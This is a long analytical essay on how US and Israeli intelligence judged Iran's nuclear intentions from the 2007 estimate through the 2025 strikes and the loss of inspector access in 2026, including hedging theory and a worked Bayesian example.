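Bolton also suspected a political motive. According to Phillips, Bolton noted that several of the officials involved came from the State Department and had long held relatively benign views of Iran's intentions. But in June, under the same leadership, the council had been ready to repeat that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. Officials determined to clear Iran would probably not have written that draft. New intelligence better explains the reversal, although bias could still have affected the wording of the final estimate.

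### What made Iran stop

The agencies had high confidence that Iran stopped mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of its secret nuclear work. In *Misreading the Iran Report*, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger thought the American invasion of Iraq was a more plausible cause. By fall 2003, US troops had overthrown the governments of two of Iran's neighbors, and the United States had justified the Iraq war as necessary to remove weapons of mass destruction. Kissinger wrongly dated the halt to February 2003, before the invasion, but the correct date of fall 2003 supports his argument better.

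The dispute matters because the reason for a halt affects how long it might last and what could prolong it. The agencies inferred that Iran's leaders weighed costs and benefits, so more pressure, combined with opportunities for security and prestige, might persuade them to extend the halt. If they had stopped because they feared an invasion, they might restart the program once an invasion seemed less likely, as it may have by 2005, when the American army was struggling in Iraq.

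There is evidence for both causes. Goodman and Bowen describe a year of growing diplomatic and economic pressure. In 2003 the IAEA discovered that Iran had irradiated bismuth, which can produce polonium for a bomb's neutron source, and that military organizations owned most of the workshops making centrifuge parts. European governments made a trade agreement conditional on settling the nuclear issue, when Iran's trade with the European Union was worth about $15.4 billion a year. Japan tied investment in Iranian oil to the Additional Protocol. Iran also had reason to stop before inspectors found unmistakable weapons work.

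However, intelligence that the IAEA later received linked the halt to events in and around Iraq. Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister, attributed a slowdown in 2003 to "the height of American militarism", according to Israel National News. The invasion may have worked in the opposite way to the one Kissinger had in mind, by removing the enemy Iran had been fighting when it revived its weapons effort in the 1980s.

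All these pressures came within a few months of one another, so we cannot tell from their timing which was decisive. Best points out that the published judgments did not make clear whether "international pressure" included the fall of Saddam Hussein. The agencies may have had better evidence in the classified text, but the public evidence does not justify high confidence in this judgment.

Kissinger added a more worrying theory that Iran might have changed the order of its work without giving up its goal. It would enrich uranium openly, as a civilian program, and add the warhead once it had the material. The theory predicted a lack of warhead work in 2007, so that lack could not refute it. Later years were a better test, because by 2022 Iran could produce the material quickly. Three years later, US intelligence still assessed that Iran was not building a bomb. Iran either was not following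 such a plan or was waiting much longer than the plan required.

### Missiles and enrichment

Kissinger and Phillips both argued that the agencies had concentrated on the least important part of a bomb program. James Schlesinger, a former CIA director and defense secretary, wrote that they had used a definition that excluded the main cause of international alarm, the production of fissile material. Squassoni likewise notes that proliferation analysts generally assume a state can finish a weapon within six months of obtaining the material.

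The agencies did cover enrichment. They reported that Iran had made significant progress installing centrifuges at Natanz in 2007 but still had technical problems running them, and they estimated when Iran could produce enough material for a weapon. They gave these findings too little emphasis, which was a serious fault because few people read that far.

The published judgments omitted Iran's missiles. Phillips argues that the longer-range ones were too inaccurate to make military sense without nuclear warheads, and quotes a defense expert's claim that every state with missiles of such range had sought nuclear warheads for them. This is some evidence that Iran wanted a nuclear option, but it is weak evidence against a halt in 2003, because a government could keep improving its missiles while work on warhead design was stopped. The 2007 judgments should have mentioned the missiles, but doing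 so would not have changed the finding about weaponization.

### Ended or dispersed

Israel disputed the finding itself. Barak accepted that Iran might have halted its military program in 2003, but said Israel believed it had since resumed work on a weapon. According to an anonymous defense official in The Jerusalem Post's *Barak to tell President Bush*, Israel's intelligence did not differ greatly from what the Americans had cited, but its analysts concluded that the weapons effort was continuing.

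The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Decoding the U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2007) explains why Israel drew the opposite conclusion to the Estimate's from similar evidence. As the likeliest target, Israel could not risk underestimating the threat, so it used worst-case analysis, which starts from capabilities because outsiders can only guess at intentions. That may be a reasonable way to plan a defense, but it makes the conclusion depend on how harmful a mistake would be, and an assumption adopted for safety is not evidence that Iran had restarted its weapons program.

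David Albright's objection, that some weapons work continued under better cover, is stronger. *U.S. Intelligence Estimates and the Iranian Nuclear Program*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security, which Albright founded, cites the IAEA's 2011 report in support. The American agencies had conceded part of this in 2007. They had high confidence that Iran was still doing research with commercial and conventional military uses, some of which would also be of limited use for nuclear weapons, but they did not count this research as part of the weapons program.

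Much of the dispute therefore depends on what "program" means. If it means a centrally directed effort to build a weapon, the finding that Iran halted it has held up well, and the IAEA's 2015 and 2025 assessments both support it.

The agencies' footnote, however, defined the program by its activities, including "nuclear weapon design". The computer modeling that the IAEA dates to between 2005 and 2009 was design work in the ordinary sense, even if it was incomplete. By the footnote's literal definition, then, some of the work was probably continuing while the agencies were writing that it had stopped. The Energy Department and the council, which had only moderate confidence that the halt covered everything, look the most accurate in hindsight.

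Townhall's *James Schlesinger and Alan Dershowitz Were Right About 'Stupid' Iran Intelligence* (2015) presented the IAEA's 2015 report as proof that the estimate's harshest critics had been right, but the report also supported the estimate's central claim. Iran's scattered work after 2003 shows that it preserved some skills, and perhaps the option of resuming its effort to build a bomb, but a government can do both without continuing that effort.

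US intelligence officials stood by the finding. General Ronald Burgess, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said in 2010 that the 2007 estimate's main assessments still held, but added that "we don't know what we don't know". Treverton writes that new information and reviews of older information tended to confirm the finding. A new estimate in 2010 reportedly stopped treating weaponization separately from enrichment, which met one of the main objections without withdrawing the finding.

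The agencies had less basis for judging how soon they would know of a restart. They had needed about four years to establish that Iran had stopped, and Kay asked in Gwertzman's interview how long they would need to learn that it had started again. New purchases and construction may be easier to notice than the absence of work, but a small restart might involve neither, and the council itself was not sure that it would detect one quickly. Its moderate confidence that nothing had restarted by mid-2007 therefore gave little assurance about the following year.

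When reporters asked McConnell about this in January 2009, he separated his opinion from the evidence. According to Iran Watch, he personally believed Iran intended to have nuclear weapons, but he had no evidence that it had resumed designing warheads or decided to build one. Both statements could be true, but an official finding could rest only on the second.

### The decision to publish

McConnell had not meant the public to see any of this. In October 2007 he set a policy against declassifying the key judgments of the agencies' estimates, because he worried that analysts would write differently if they expected a political debate. The agency heads followed the policy when they met on November 27, and officials briefed Bush the next day.

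According to McConnell, President Bush said the new finding was inconsistent with his public statements, and McConnell replied that it was inconsistent with his own too. Bush decided over the following weekend to declassify the judgments, and the government released them on Monday, December 3.

Fingar gave two reasons for releasing the new conclusion. The United States had spent years using its intelligence to persuade other governments to act against Iran, so it owed them an update, and officials expected the conclusion to leak. Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, worried that because the 2005 conclusion was public, Congress would accuse the administration of hiding the new one. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the defense legislation had already asked for an unclassified summary.

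Officials felt they could no longer rewrite the text, because members of Congress could compare the public and classified versions and accuse them of manipulation, as had happened over Iraq. Hadley compared the affair to a Greek tragedy. A reform meant to prevent misleading summaries had led the government to publish a summary that was not written for the public.

There had also been little preparation for the release. Fingar recalled warning a few senior officials weeks in advance that the judgment on weaponization might change. Hadley remembered the conclusions becoming final only a week before the release. At the press briefing, Hadley began with Iran's secret program, but reporters immediately asked why the government had been wrong for two years.

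Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory". Bush later wrote that momentum for new sanctions faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. The Arms Control Association reported that the estimate's release seemed to have created another obstacle to a third sanctions resolution. The agencies had credited international pressure with stopping the weapons program, and publishing their finding weakened that pressure.

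The estimate probably delayed and weakened the sanctions campaign, but it did not end it. On February 5, 2008, McConnell told senators that the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany had agreed on new sanctions to take to the UN. At the same hearing, which Iran Watch excerpts, Senator Evan Bayh complained that Russia had begun delivering reactor fuel to Iran almost immediately after the estimate's release. McConnell answered that Iran had accepted strict Russian controls on the fuel. Russia was also telling Iran that it had no need to enrich uranium itself.

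The estimate may have had a greater effect on military plans. Goodman and Bowen thought the finding removed any grounds for an attack for the foreseeable future. This was a drawback for critics who saw the threat of force as useful leverage, but presumably a relief to members of Congress who had asked for the estimate because they feared a war.

### What they would have written instead

McConnell told reporters in 2009 that he would have begun with the three components of a nuclear weapons program and would have made clear that Iran had stopped warhead design but was still enriching uranium and building missiles. He had earlier told senators that he would have added a small diagram.

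Kay proposed a similar correction, that Iran had halted its secret weapon design work while continuing the rest of its "secret weapons program", including enrichment. This version is clear about what continued, but it treats enrichment as part of a weapons program, although Iran was now enriching openly and the agencies did not know whether it intended to build a weapon. McConnell's version is better because it reports which activities continued without assuming their purpose.

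Treverton says the estimate should have opened with a conspicuous warning that it was not about Iran's civilian nuclear program. He would have preferred a broader estimate, since policymakers wanted to know how worried they should be about all of Iran's nuclear activities. He also thinks agencies should assume that any important judgment will become public and write it accordingly. McConnell still wanted the judgments kept secret, but written with enough context that they would not mislead anyone if they came out.

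Hadley suggested that the agencies change how they present uncertainty by using a pie chart of everything the government would like to know, with larger slices for more important questions. Whether Iran was weaponizing would have been a significant slice, but smaller than the one for enrichment. Each slice would also show how much the agencies knew. Readers could then have seen at once that the agencies' high confidence applied to the less important question. The weakness is that someone has to decide the size of each slice, which is partly a policy judgment.

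The agencies had used a different format at least once, in 1990, when they set out four possible futures for the Soviet Union on a single page, each with a rough probability. Treverton cites a review of 379 declassified estimates that found no other example of this format. For Iran, such a page might have given separate probabilities to a lasting halt, a pause and a hidden restart, so that readers kept the unlikely but dangerous cases in mind.

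Treverton distinguishes puzzles, which better information could solve, from mysteries, which depend on choices that people may not yet have made. Whether Iranian engineers were designing a warhead in 2007 was a puzzle, while what Iran's leaders would eventually do with their enriched uranium was a mystery, since they may not have decided themselves. The new intelligence went a long way toward answering the first question, but many readers took it as an answer to the second as well.

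## Telling hedging from a decision to build

In 2007 US intelligence agencies did not know whether Iran intended to build nuclear weapons. They were still trying to answer that question in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran partly because it believed Iran was already on its way to a bomb.

A government that only wants the option of a bomb behaves much like one that has secretly decided to build it, so analysts have to look for things a government would do only after deciding to build. There may be few of these until the bomb is nearly finished.

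### Why a state would stop short

The idea of hedging came from attempts to explain why so few countries had built the bomb, when experts in the 1960s had predicted dozens of nuclear-armed states. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, credited mainly American policy, but also found that some countries had stopped partway and kept their options open. Bowen and Moran (2014), in *Iran's Nuclear Programme*, explain that Levite placed hedging between pursuing a weapon and giving one up, with Britain, Egypt, Sweden and above all Japan as examples. Levite thought the NPT had encouraged hedging, because it forbids weapons but lets its members make the material for them. Hedging appealed to countries mainly because it could deter their enemies and give them leverage over other governments, especially the United States.

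The political scientist George Quester pointed out in 1972 that a state could stockpile plutonium before designing any bomb, and so honestly deny that it was working on one. Even a truthful denial may reveal little about what a government plans to do next.

Brewer's *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* summarizes two more recent theories of when hedging benefits a state. Tristan Volpe argues that a hedger has to convince others both that it could build a bomb and that it won't if they meet its demands. A state that has only just learned to make fissile material can do both. A state much closer to a bomb can easily show that it could build one, but nobody trusts its promise not to. Matthew Fuhrmann argues that latent capability can deter an attack if the state can make fissile material, has a great deal at stake, and is not running a program unambiguously meant for weapons.

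If Fuhrmann is right, a hedger benefits from keeping others unsure what its program is for. Some of the uncertainty about Iran may therefore have been deliberate. Better intelligence would not necessarily have removed it, since Iran's leaders themselves may not have decided whether to build a weapon.

Vipin Narang, in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), sorts hedgers by how far they go. Technical hedgers develop the relevant industry and leave the rest for later. Insurance hedgers prepare more seriously in case a threat grows or an ally abandons them. Hard hedgers try to reach the threshold, with "many of the pieces in place for a functional weapons program", and lack only the political decision. Narang's criteria for a hard hedger are the ability to make weapons-grade material, theoretical work on weapons, work on delivery vehicles, and a mainstream debate about whether to get the bomb. Brewer finds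 that Iran met all four from 2023 to 2025. But a state that had secretly decided to build would also meet them, so they can't be used to tell whether a state means to stop at the threshold.

### Equipment, speeches and negotiations

Levite defined hedging but did not explain how outsiders could recognize it. Bowen and Moran proposed looking at technical, narrative and diplomatic evidence together.

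The technical evidence covers how close a state's equipment brings it to a bomb, whether a civilian purpose explains that equipment, how much the state hides, and whether its military is involved. Iran's only power reactor ran on Russian fuel, and a second was probably 10 to 15 years away. Yet Bowen and Moran's later article notes that Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by April 2015. Iran had also bought equipment secretly. One Iranian firm used Turkish front companies and false paperwork to get German valves for a heavy-water reactor, and reportedly received 1,163 of the 1,767 it wanted.

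The narrative evidence is what leaders tell their own people. Iran's leaders presented opposition to the nuclear program as an attempt to deny the country technology, rights and status. Politicians from rival factions supported the program on those grounds, but Bowen and Moran found no similar consensus for a bomb. After years of promising the public that the program was peaceful, the government would have faced political attacks at home if caught making a weapon.

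Diplomatic evidence is how a state behaves once it comes under suspicion. Iran repeatedly agreed to talks and then pulled out, while its program advanced. In October 2009 it accepted in principle a plan to send much of its enriched uranium abroad in return for reactor fuel, but it backed out after President Ahmadinejad's rivals attacked the deal. Iran may have been stalling, but it also looks as if the government could not get its own factions to agree. Bowen and Moran therefore concluded that Iran was hedging as much "by default" as "by design". It could neither give up the program nor openly turn it into a weapons program.

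They found no public evidence, as of 2014, that Iran was doing more than hedging. That conclusion was reasonable, but their method is better at telling a hedger from an ordinary nuclear power industry than from a state that has decided to build. They acknowledge that excess capability, undeclared facilities and illicit purchases can occur whether a state is hedging or has decided to build. A government that had secretly decided to build would also have good reason to keep negotiating and telling its public that the program was peaceful.

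North Korea shows how long the uncertainty can last. American officials raised suspicions about its program in 1985, the year it signed the NPT. North Korea froze parts of the program at times, threatened to leave the treaty in 1993 and left in 2003. Its long-standing pursuit of a weapon became clear only gradually, and a nuclear test removed all doubt in 2006. An analyst applying Bowen and Moran's three tests in the mid-1990s might well have called North Korea a hedger.

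### Khamenei's religious ruling

Iranian officials often said that a fatwa, or religious ruling, prohibited them from building a bomb. Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader throughout this period, had declared nuclear weapons forbidden. In 2012 the head of Iran's judiciary called the fatwa the best guarantee that Iran would never try to make them.

Bowen and Moran were skeptical of Khamenei's nuclear ruling. Nobody had published it, and the historian Ali Ansari doubted that Khamenei's statements amounted to an unqualified, binding decree. Officials had also treated fatwas flexibly, arguing when it suited them that Ayatollah Khomeini's fatwa against the novelist Salman Rushdie was only a religious opinion. In 2012 Iran's foreign minister offered to register the nuclear ruling at the United Nations as a legally binding document, but nothing came of it. Khamenei himself said that Iran did not want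 nuclear weapons, but that if it did, no power could stop it.

The man who issued Iran's ruling could also revoke it. Bowen and Moran compare the ruling to what Llewelyn Hughes calls "institutional hedging" in Japan, where policymakers made sure they could overcome the formal barriers to a bomb.

The ruling still had some value as evidence. Officials had cited it for years, so abandoning it would have hurt them politically, and a public argument about dropping it would have been a warning sign. By late 2024 they were using it as a threat. Kamal Kharrazi, the Khamenei adviser who had said in 2022 that Iran could make a bomb but had not decided to, now said that only the ruling was stopping Iran from making one.

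### From denial to threat

Iran began exceeding the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal in 2019, but for several years its officials mostly threatened to enrich more uranium rather than to build a bomb. Brewer dates the change in their threats to the regional war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023.

At first Iranian officials boasted about what Iran already had. In January 2024 a television interviewer asked Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, whether it was time to produce nuclear weapons. Eslami answered that Iran had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules, which is close to the textbook reason for a state to hedge. A month later his predecessor, Ali Akbar Salehi, compared a bomb to a car and said Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, each for its own purpose.

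In April, Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Syria, and Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. While Iran waited for Israel's response, the general in charge of protecting its nuclear sites warned that threats against them could lead Iran to revise its nuclear doctrine. In May, Kharrazi said Iran would have no choice but to change its doctrine if its existence were threatened. According to Brewer, this was the first conflict in which Iranian officials threatened to build nuclear weapons if others crossed certain lines. Some of these statements were probably planned, and others were part of a real argument within the regime. Even some reformists expressed sympathy for the idea.

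A threat to build a bomb *if attacked* implies that the decision is still open. A government that had secretly decided to build one would have good reason not to draw attention to it. Iran's threats in spring 2024 were therefore alarming as signs of what it might do, but also some evidence that it had not yet decided.

The threats became rarer that fall, although Iran was in more danger. Israel had by then killed Hezbollah's leader and destroyed about two-thirds of the group's rockets and missiles, and Iran had fired more missiles at Israel on October 1. While Iran waited for Israel's response, 39 of the 290 members of parliament called for a change in defense doctrine. Eslami, by contrast, stressed that parliament would have to approve leaving the NPT, with 90 days for talks after that. Brewer thinks Iran's leaders had concluded that threatening to build a bomb was more likely to provoke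 an attack than prevent one. A more worrying explanation is that they made fewer threats because they had more to hide.

Around March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence detected Iranian scientists secretly working on computer modeling, explosives and metallurgy that could help them build a bomb. The work continued into the summer. American officials said it could "shrink the knowledge gap" Iran would face in building a bomb, but that it did not mean Iran had decided to build one and was not part of a renewed weapons program. In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began exploring ways to make a cruder device more quickly.

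Israel's retaliation on October 26, 2024, hit a building that Iran had used for explosives tests in its old weapons program. Some Israeli officials alleged that Iran was using it for weapons work again.

This research is stronger evidence of a weapons purpose than the uranium stock, because making reactor fuel does not require it. But it is weaker evidence of a decision to build. Iran had lost much of its protection in 2024, including its most advanced air defenses, and had reason to fear that it could not build a bomb quickly enough in a crisis. A country that was still hedging would try to shorten the time it needed. Brewer thinks Iran did this, moving closer to a bomb without giving up hedging.

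Iran's diplomacy fits this view. In September 2024 its foreign minister described the 2015 deal as a framework for a new one, and in January 2025 Iranian officials met European diplomats in Geneva. Iran may have been stalling, as Bowen and Moran thought it had been a decade earlier, but a government that wanted both a deal and a weapons option would have behaved the same way.

### What US agencies stopped saying

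The wording of American assessments changed more than their best-known conclusion did. Brewer traces most of these changes.

- Until mid-2024: US agencies repeatedly stated that Iran was not doing the main work it would need to build a nuclear device it could test.
- July 2024: The agencies dropped that sentence.
- November 2024: They reported that a decades-old taboo on publicly discussing nuclear weapons was eroding in Iran, and that its underground enrichment plants made threats to build them more credible.
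- January 2025, by Brewer's dating: They judged that pressure was growing on Khamenei to reauthorize the weapons program he had halted in 2003. This appeared in their annual threat assessment for 2025, along with a judgment that public debate had "emboldened" supporters of a bomb inside the government.
- March 2025: Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorized the program.

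The sentence the agencies dropped was about what Iranian scientists were doing, while much of Gabbard's testimony was about what Khamenei had approved. New laboratory research could make the dropped sentence false without affecting the claims about Khamenei. To check those claims, the agencies needed to know what he had told a few trusted subordinates.

The agencies may have dropped the sentence because they no longer thought it was clearly true, so its removal doesn't show that they believed the opposite. The later judgment about pressure on Khamenei also makes sense only if he had not yet given in to it.

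Gabbard's testimony was therefore consistent with the earlier changes, but it was easy to misread. Someone who heard only that Iran was not building a weapon would not have known that the agencies had withdrawn a more reassuring statement eight months earlier. The agencies caused a similar problem in 2007 by putting the halt in weapons work first and the continuing enrichment further down.

### The split of June 2025

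On June 13, the day Israel began its attack, its military said it had identified "concrete progress" in Iran's efforts to produce components for a nuclear bomb. It described a secret plan to advance every part of a weapon's development, with senior scientists working on all the components. Just Security reports that Israeli intelligence thought Iran had sped up its work to make up for the loss of Hezbollah's leaders and missiles, and would soon reach "the point of no return".

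American officials described the danger differently. General Michael Kurilla, the US commander in the Middle East, called a nuclear-armed Iran a "looming threat" on June 10 but said that Khamenei had not made the final decision. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared Iran to a football team on the one-yard line and thought the lack of an order was not very informative. When asked about Gabbard's testimony, President Trump said he did not care what she had said and that Iran had been very close to having a weapon.

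| Question | Israeli position | Position of US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Could Iran quickly make enough uranium for a bomb? | Yes | Yes |
| Were its scientists doing research useful for a weapon? | Yes | Yes |
| Was this research part of a plan to develop a weapon? | Yes, a secret plan covering every component | No, it was not part of a renewed weapons program |
| Had Khamenei ordered a bomb? | Apparently not yet | No |

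Just Security argues that the two governments mostly disagreed about how to interpret the facts, not about the facts themselves. That is true of the uranium but less true of the research, because whether Iran's leaders had approved a plan to develop all the parts of a weapon is a question of fact.

The disagreement may have been narrower than the public statements suggested. Brewer writes that both countries' intelligence agencies thought Khamenei had not approved building a bomb. Just Security writes that the Israelis believed Iran had given its scientists permission to move secretly toward one. Both could be true if Khamenei had allowed preparations without ordering a weapon. Even Netanyahu gave a fairly loose timetable when he defended the attack, saying that Iran might have needed a year or only a few months.

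The governments also disagreed about how much risk they could accept. Israel expected Iran's missile arsenal to grow from about 2,500 to 8,000 within two years. Iran's air defenses and Hezbollah were weak but might recover. The Israeli army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, cited Iran's missiles, the weakness of its allies and its nuclear progress as reasons for attacking. The first two would have made an early attack attractive even if Iran was only hedging.

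American policy changed without any comparable change in the intelligence about Khamenei's intentions. In October 2024 Israel left Iran's enrichment plants alone, which Brewer attributes mainly to pressure from the Biden administration. In April 2025 Trump refused Netanyahu's request for bombs that could penetrate the underground plant at Fordow, because his officials hoped talks would succeed. Two months later, with Israel already at war with Iran, American aircraft bombed Fordow. That June, Gabbard's estimate of "weeks to months" concerned Iran's capability, not a decision by Khamenei to build.

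### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, helps show where such disagreements come from. The numbers below are illustrative, and the example assumes that Iran is either hedging or has decided to build.

Suppose an analyst starts by thinking there is a 10 percent chance that Iran has decided to build a bomb. The odds are then 1 to 9. The rule for updating them is:

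new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if Iran has decided ÷ chance of seeing it if Iran is hedging)

The analyst then learns that Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium has grown. Suppose there was a 0.9 chance of this if Iran had decided to build and a 0.8 chance if it was hedging. Dividing 0.9 by 0.8 gives 1.125, so odds of 1 to 9 become odds of 1 to 8, and the probability that Iran has decided to build rises only from 10 percent to about 11. The growth is alarming, but it is weak evidence of a decision to build because Iran would probably have enlarged the stock even if it was hedging.

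The next piece of evidence, such as a credible report that Khamenei has ordered a weapon, is 20 times more likely if Iran has decided to build one than if it hasn't. It raises the odds of a decision to 20 to 8, or a probability of about 71 percent.

Many weak signs are a poor substitute for strong evidence. Ten independent signs as weak as the uranium stock would raise the original 10 percent to only about 27 percent. The real increase would be smaller, because the signs would not be independent. A single policy of hedging could explain the uranium, the secrecy and the front companies.

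The modeling, explosives and metallurgy research lies in between. If it were two or three times more likely under a decision to build than under hedging, it would raise the 11 percent probability to between 20 and 27 percent. An Israeli analyst who believed the research belonged to an approved plan would use a much higher ratio than an American analyst who thought scientists were filling gaps in their knowledge.

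Careful analysts can also disagree widely about the same intelligence if they start from different estimates. Given the uranium stock and the report of an order, an analyst who starts at 2 percent ends at about 31 percent, while one who starts at 30 percent ends at about 91 percent.

Governments can also agree on the probability that Iran has decided to build a bomb and still disagree about what to do. Suppose war would certainly prevent a bomb, and governments care only about the harm from each. A government that thinks an Iranian bomb would be 20 times as harmful as a war should attack once the probability exceeds 5 percent, while one that thinks it would be only twice as harmful should wait until the probability exceeds 50 percent. At 11 percent, only the first would attack. In reality, a war might only delay a bomb, or might persuade Iran to build one, and both possibilities are reasons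 to require a higher probability before attacking.

### How often past estimates were wrong

The report of Khamenei's order was such strong evidence in this example because it was assumed to be reliable. The history of nuclear intelligence gives some idea of how safe that assumption is, although scholars disagree about how reliable that intelligence has been.

*Misunderestimation (2006)*, a conference paper that preceded a 2014 article by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, examined American estimates of 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States overestimated their programs much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that a count Montgomery presented in 2010 showed overestimates of nuclear capability in 9 of 16 cases, including Iran. Montgomery blamed existing policy for many of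 the errors. For North Korea, for example, the warnings became more ominous as American policy became more hostile.

Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, used Cold War archives to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Bollfrass calculated that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, found that agencies did not usually inflate the danger unless they expected an arms race.

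Part of the difference may come from what the researchers counted. Montgomery's figure counts each country once, however many estimates the agencies made of it, while Bollfrass's percentage is of individual estimates. The agencies could therefore have been badly wrong in a few cases and still have made a long run of correct routine judgments. That would not explain why the two researchers disagree about which kind of error is more common.

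These two figures suggest a range to try in the example, though neither measures how often agencies wrongly report that a hedger has decided to build a bomb. Suppose the agencies would always detect a real decision. Their report would then be 20 times more likely under a decision than under hedging only if they gave a false alarm in just one hedging case out of 20. The table starts from the 11 percent reached after the uranium evidence.

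| Chance of a false alarm if Iran is only hedging | Probability that Iran has decided, after the report |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (the original example) | About 71 percent |
| 1 in 10 (roughly Bollfrass's overall error rate) | About 56 percent |
| 9 in 16 (Montgomery's rate of overestimates) | About 18 percent |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because exaggerating how far a country's engineers have progressed is a different mistake from inventing an order by its leader. But even in the middle row, a strong case that the country has decided to build weakens to nearly even odds.

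Intelligence agencies also tend to misjudge programs like Iran's. Bollfrass found that estimates were less accurate for large, complex programs and those that relied heavily on imports. Stricter inspections made estimates more accurate, but Iran had cut back its cooperation with inspectors in 2021. Analysts did better when they noted which restrictions a government refused to accept, since these could reveal the options it wanted to keep. Iran's insistence on enriching uranium at home was such a refusal, but it again suggests hedging more clearly than it suggests a decision to build.

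The people making these judgments also tend to be too sure of them. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think (2025)*, a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that the officials shared the public's common biases in judging uncertainty, and that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. An official who puts the chance of a false alarm at 1 in 20 should therefore check whether the conclusion would still hold at 1 in 10.

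### When the distinction may stop mattering

Brewer writes that at Iran's level of capability, whether it had decided to build a bomb could seem to policymakers like "a distinction without a difference". If a leader can reverse a decision not to build in an afternoon, and his engineers can carry out the new one soon after, knowing that he has not yet decided offers little comfort. Better probability estimates cannot solve this problem. By Fuhrmann's criteria, Iran's ambiguity should have helped protect it, but its uranium and secret research had made its enemies unwilling to rely on that ambiguity.

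The best reply is that building a bomb takes time after the order is given. American intelligence estimated in June 2025 that Iran would need three to eight months to make even a crude device. During that time, engineers would have had to assemble parts and move or further enrich uranium, and other governments might have noticed. Brewer thinks Israel's intelligence was good enough that it could expect to detect a dash for a bomb before Iran finished. If so, Israel had less need to attack before Iran decided to build one, because it could have kept its aircraft ready and waited for signs of an order.

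Waiting also leaves the hedger a reason not to build a bomb. If a government expects an attack whether or not it has decided to build, it gains nothing by holding back and may conclude that only a finished bomb will protect it. Brewer notes that American and Israeli military superiority had probably already pushed Iran to advance its program, which made an attack more likely.

Israel could answer that waiting was also risky. Iran was rebuilding its missile forces, and an attack might have become much harder by the time evidence of an order appeared. The secret research was also reducing the work left to do after an order, which left less time to notice one. The case for waiting was strongest while Iran still had months of visible work ahead of it, and weakened as its scientists completed more of that work in secret.

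## Watching for a decision when inspectors are shut out

Waiting for Iran to decide to build a bomb is safe only if other governments would learn of the decision in time to stop Iran. Until June 2025, inspectors helped them by regularly measuring Iran's enriched uranium. Iran has since kept the inspectors away from the bombed sites. In February 2026 a second war began with strikes that killed Ali Khamenei, the leader whose orders American intelligence had been watching for.

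### The race between breakout and detection

A warning comes in time if:

time to detect + time to agree + time to act < time Iran still needs to finish a bomb

Detecting a decision includes ruling out innocent explanations. Reaching agreement among governments can be slow, as it was in 2005, when the IAEA's Board waited months before reporting Iran to the Security Council. A government willing to act alone, as Israel was in 2025, can skip most of that step.

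Suppose Iran had diverted some of its 60 percent uranium in spring 2025, the day after an inspection. IAEA guidelines call for checking such material every month, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), so 30 days might have passed before anyone noticed. If governments then took two weeks to agree on a response and another week to act, they would have responded 51 days after the diversion. That would have been too late to stop Iran from making bomb material, which would have taken about a week, but soon enough to interrupt the three to eight months of work on a crude device.

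Other governments face an earlier deadline, however, because they can bomb the uranium only while they know where it is. Once it has left a known site, they may be sure that Iran is building a weapon and still be unable to stop it.

The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. This lengthened the time Iran would need to make a bomb, though it is hard to say by how much. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (Zimmt, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, estimates that Iran still has at least several hundred advanced centrifuges, which may be enough for a bomb. Turning 44 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, a tenth of Iran's stock, into 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium takes about 56 separative work units if the operators leave the waste at 20 percent. If 300 centrifuges work and each does four units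 a year, a rough figure for Iran's newer models, they would need about 17 days.

The 17 days begin only when the centrifuges are installed and running with the uranium on site. Getting that far could take weeks or many months, and Iran would still have to make the device. The strikes therefore probably slowed a breakout mainly by adding preparation at the start. Other governments would now have to detect that preparation without inspectors.

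Several signs could mark a decision to build, some more clearly than others.

| Sign | Why a hedging government might do it anyway | How outsiders could learn of it now |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the 60 percent uranium | To protect it from bombs or a commando raid | Satellites, spies |
| Enriching to 90 percent | To put pressure on negotiators | Spies, if the plant is secret |
| Shaping uranium metal into bomb parts | To practice, though this would be very risky | Spies, intercepted messages |
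| Leaving the NPT | As a protest or a bargaining move | Iran has to give three months' notice |
| Dropping the religious ruling against the bomb | To make its threats more credible | A public announcement, if there is one |
| Preparing a nuclear test | Hardly any reason | Satellites before, seismometers after |

The most visible signs are mostly ambiguous. Work on a bomb's metal parts would be much stronger evidence than leaving the treaty, but engineers could do it in an ordinary-looking workshop. A nuclear test would show that Iran had decided to build a bomb, but too late to prevent the first one. Zimmt cites the Iranian commentator Davud Heshmati, who argues that a bomb requires testing and that Iran could not keep a test secret. He is right about secrecy, but a bomb does not always require a test, since the United States dropped a gun-type bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the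 design.

### What the inspectors can no longer see

Inspectors lost access in stages. In November 2025 Grossi told the IAEA Board that they had returned to many of the facilities that the June strikes had not hit. By fall 2026 they were visiting only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel and was never the main worry. They inspected it from September 12 to 15.

The main worry is Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. By November 2026, inspectors had missed about 17 monthly checks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's Board that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" (an unbroken inspection record) of this stock, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

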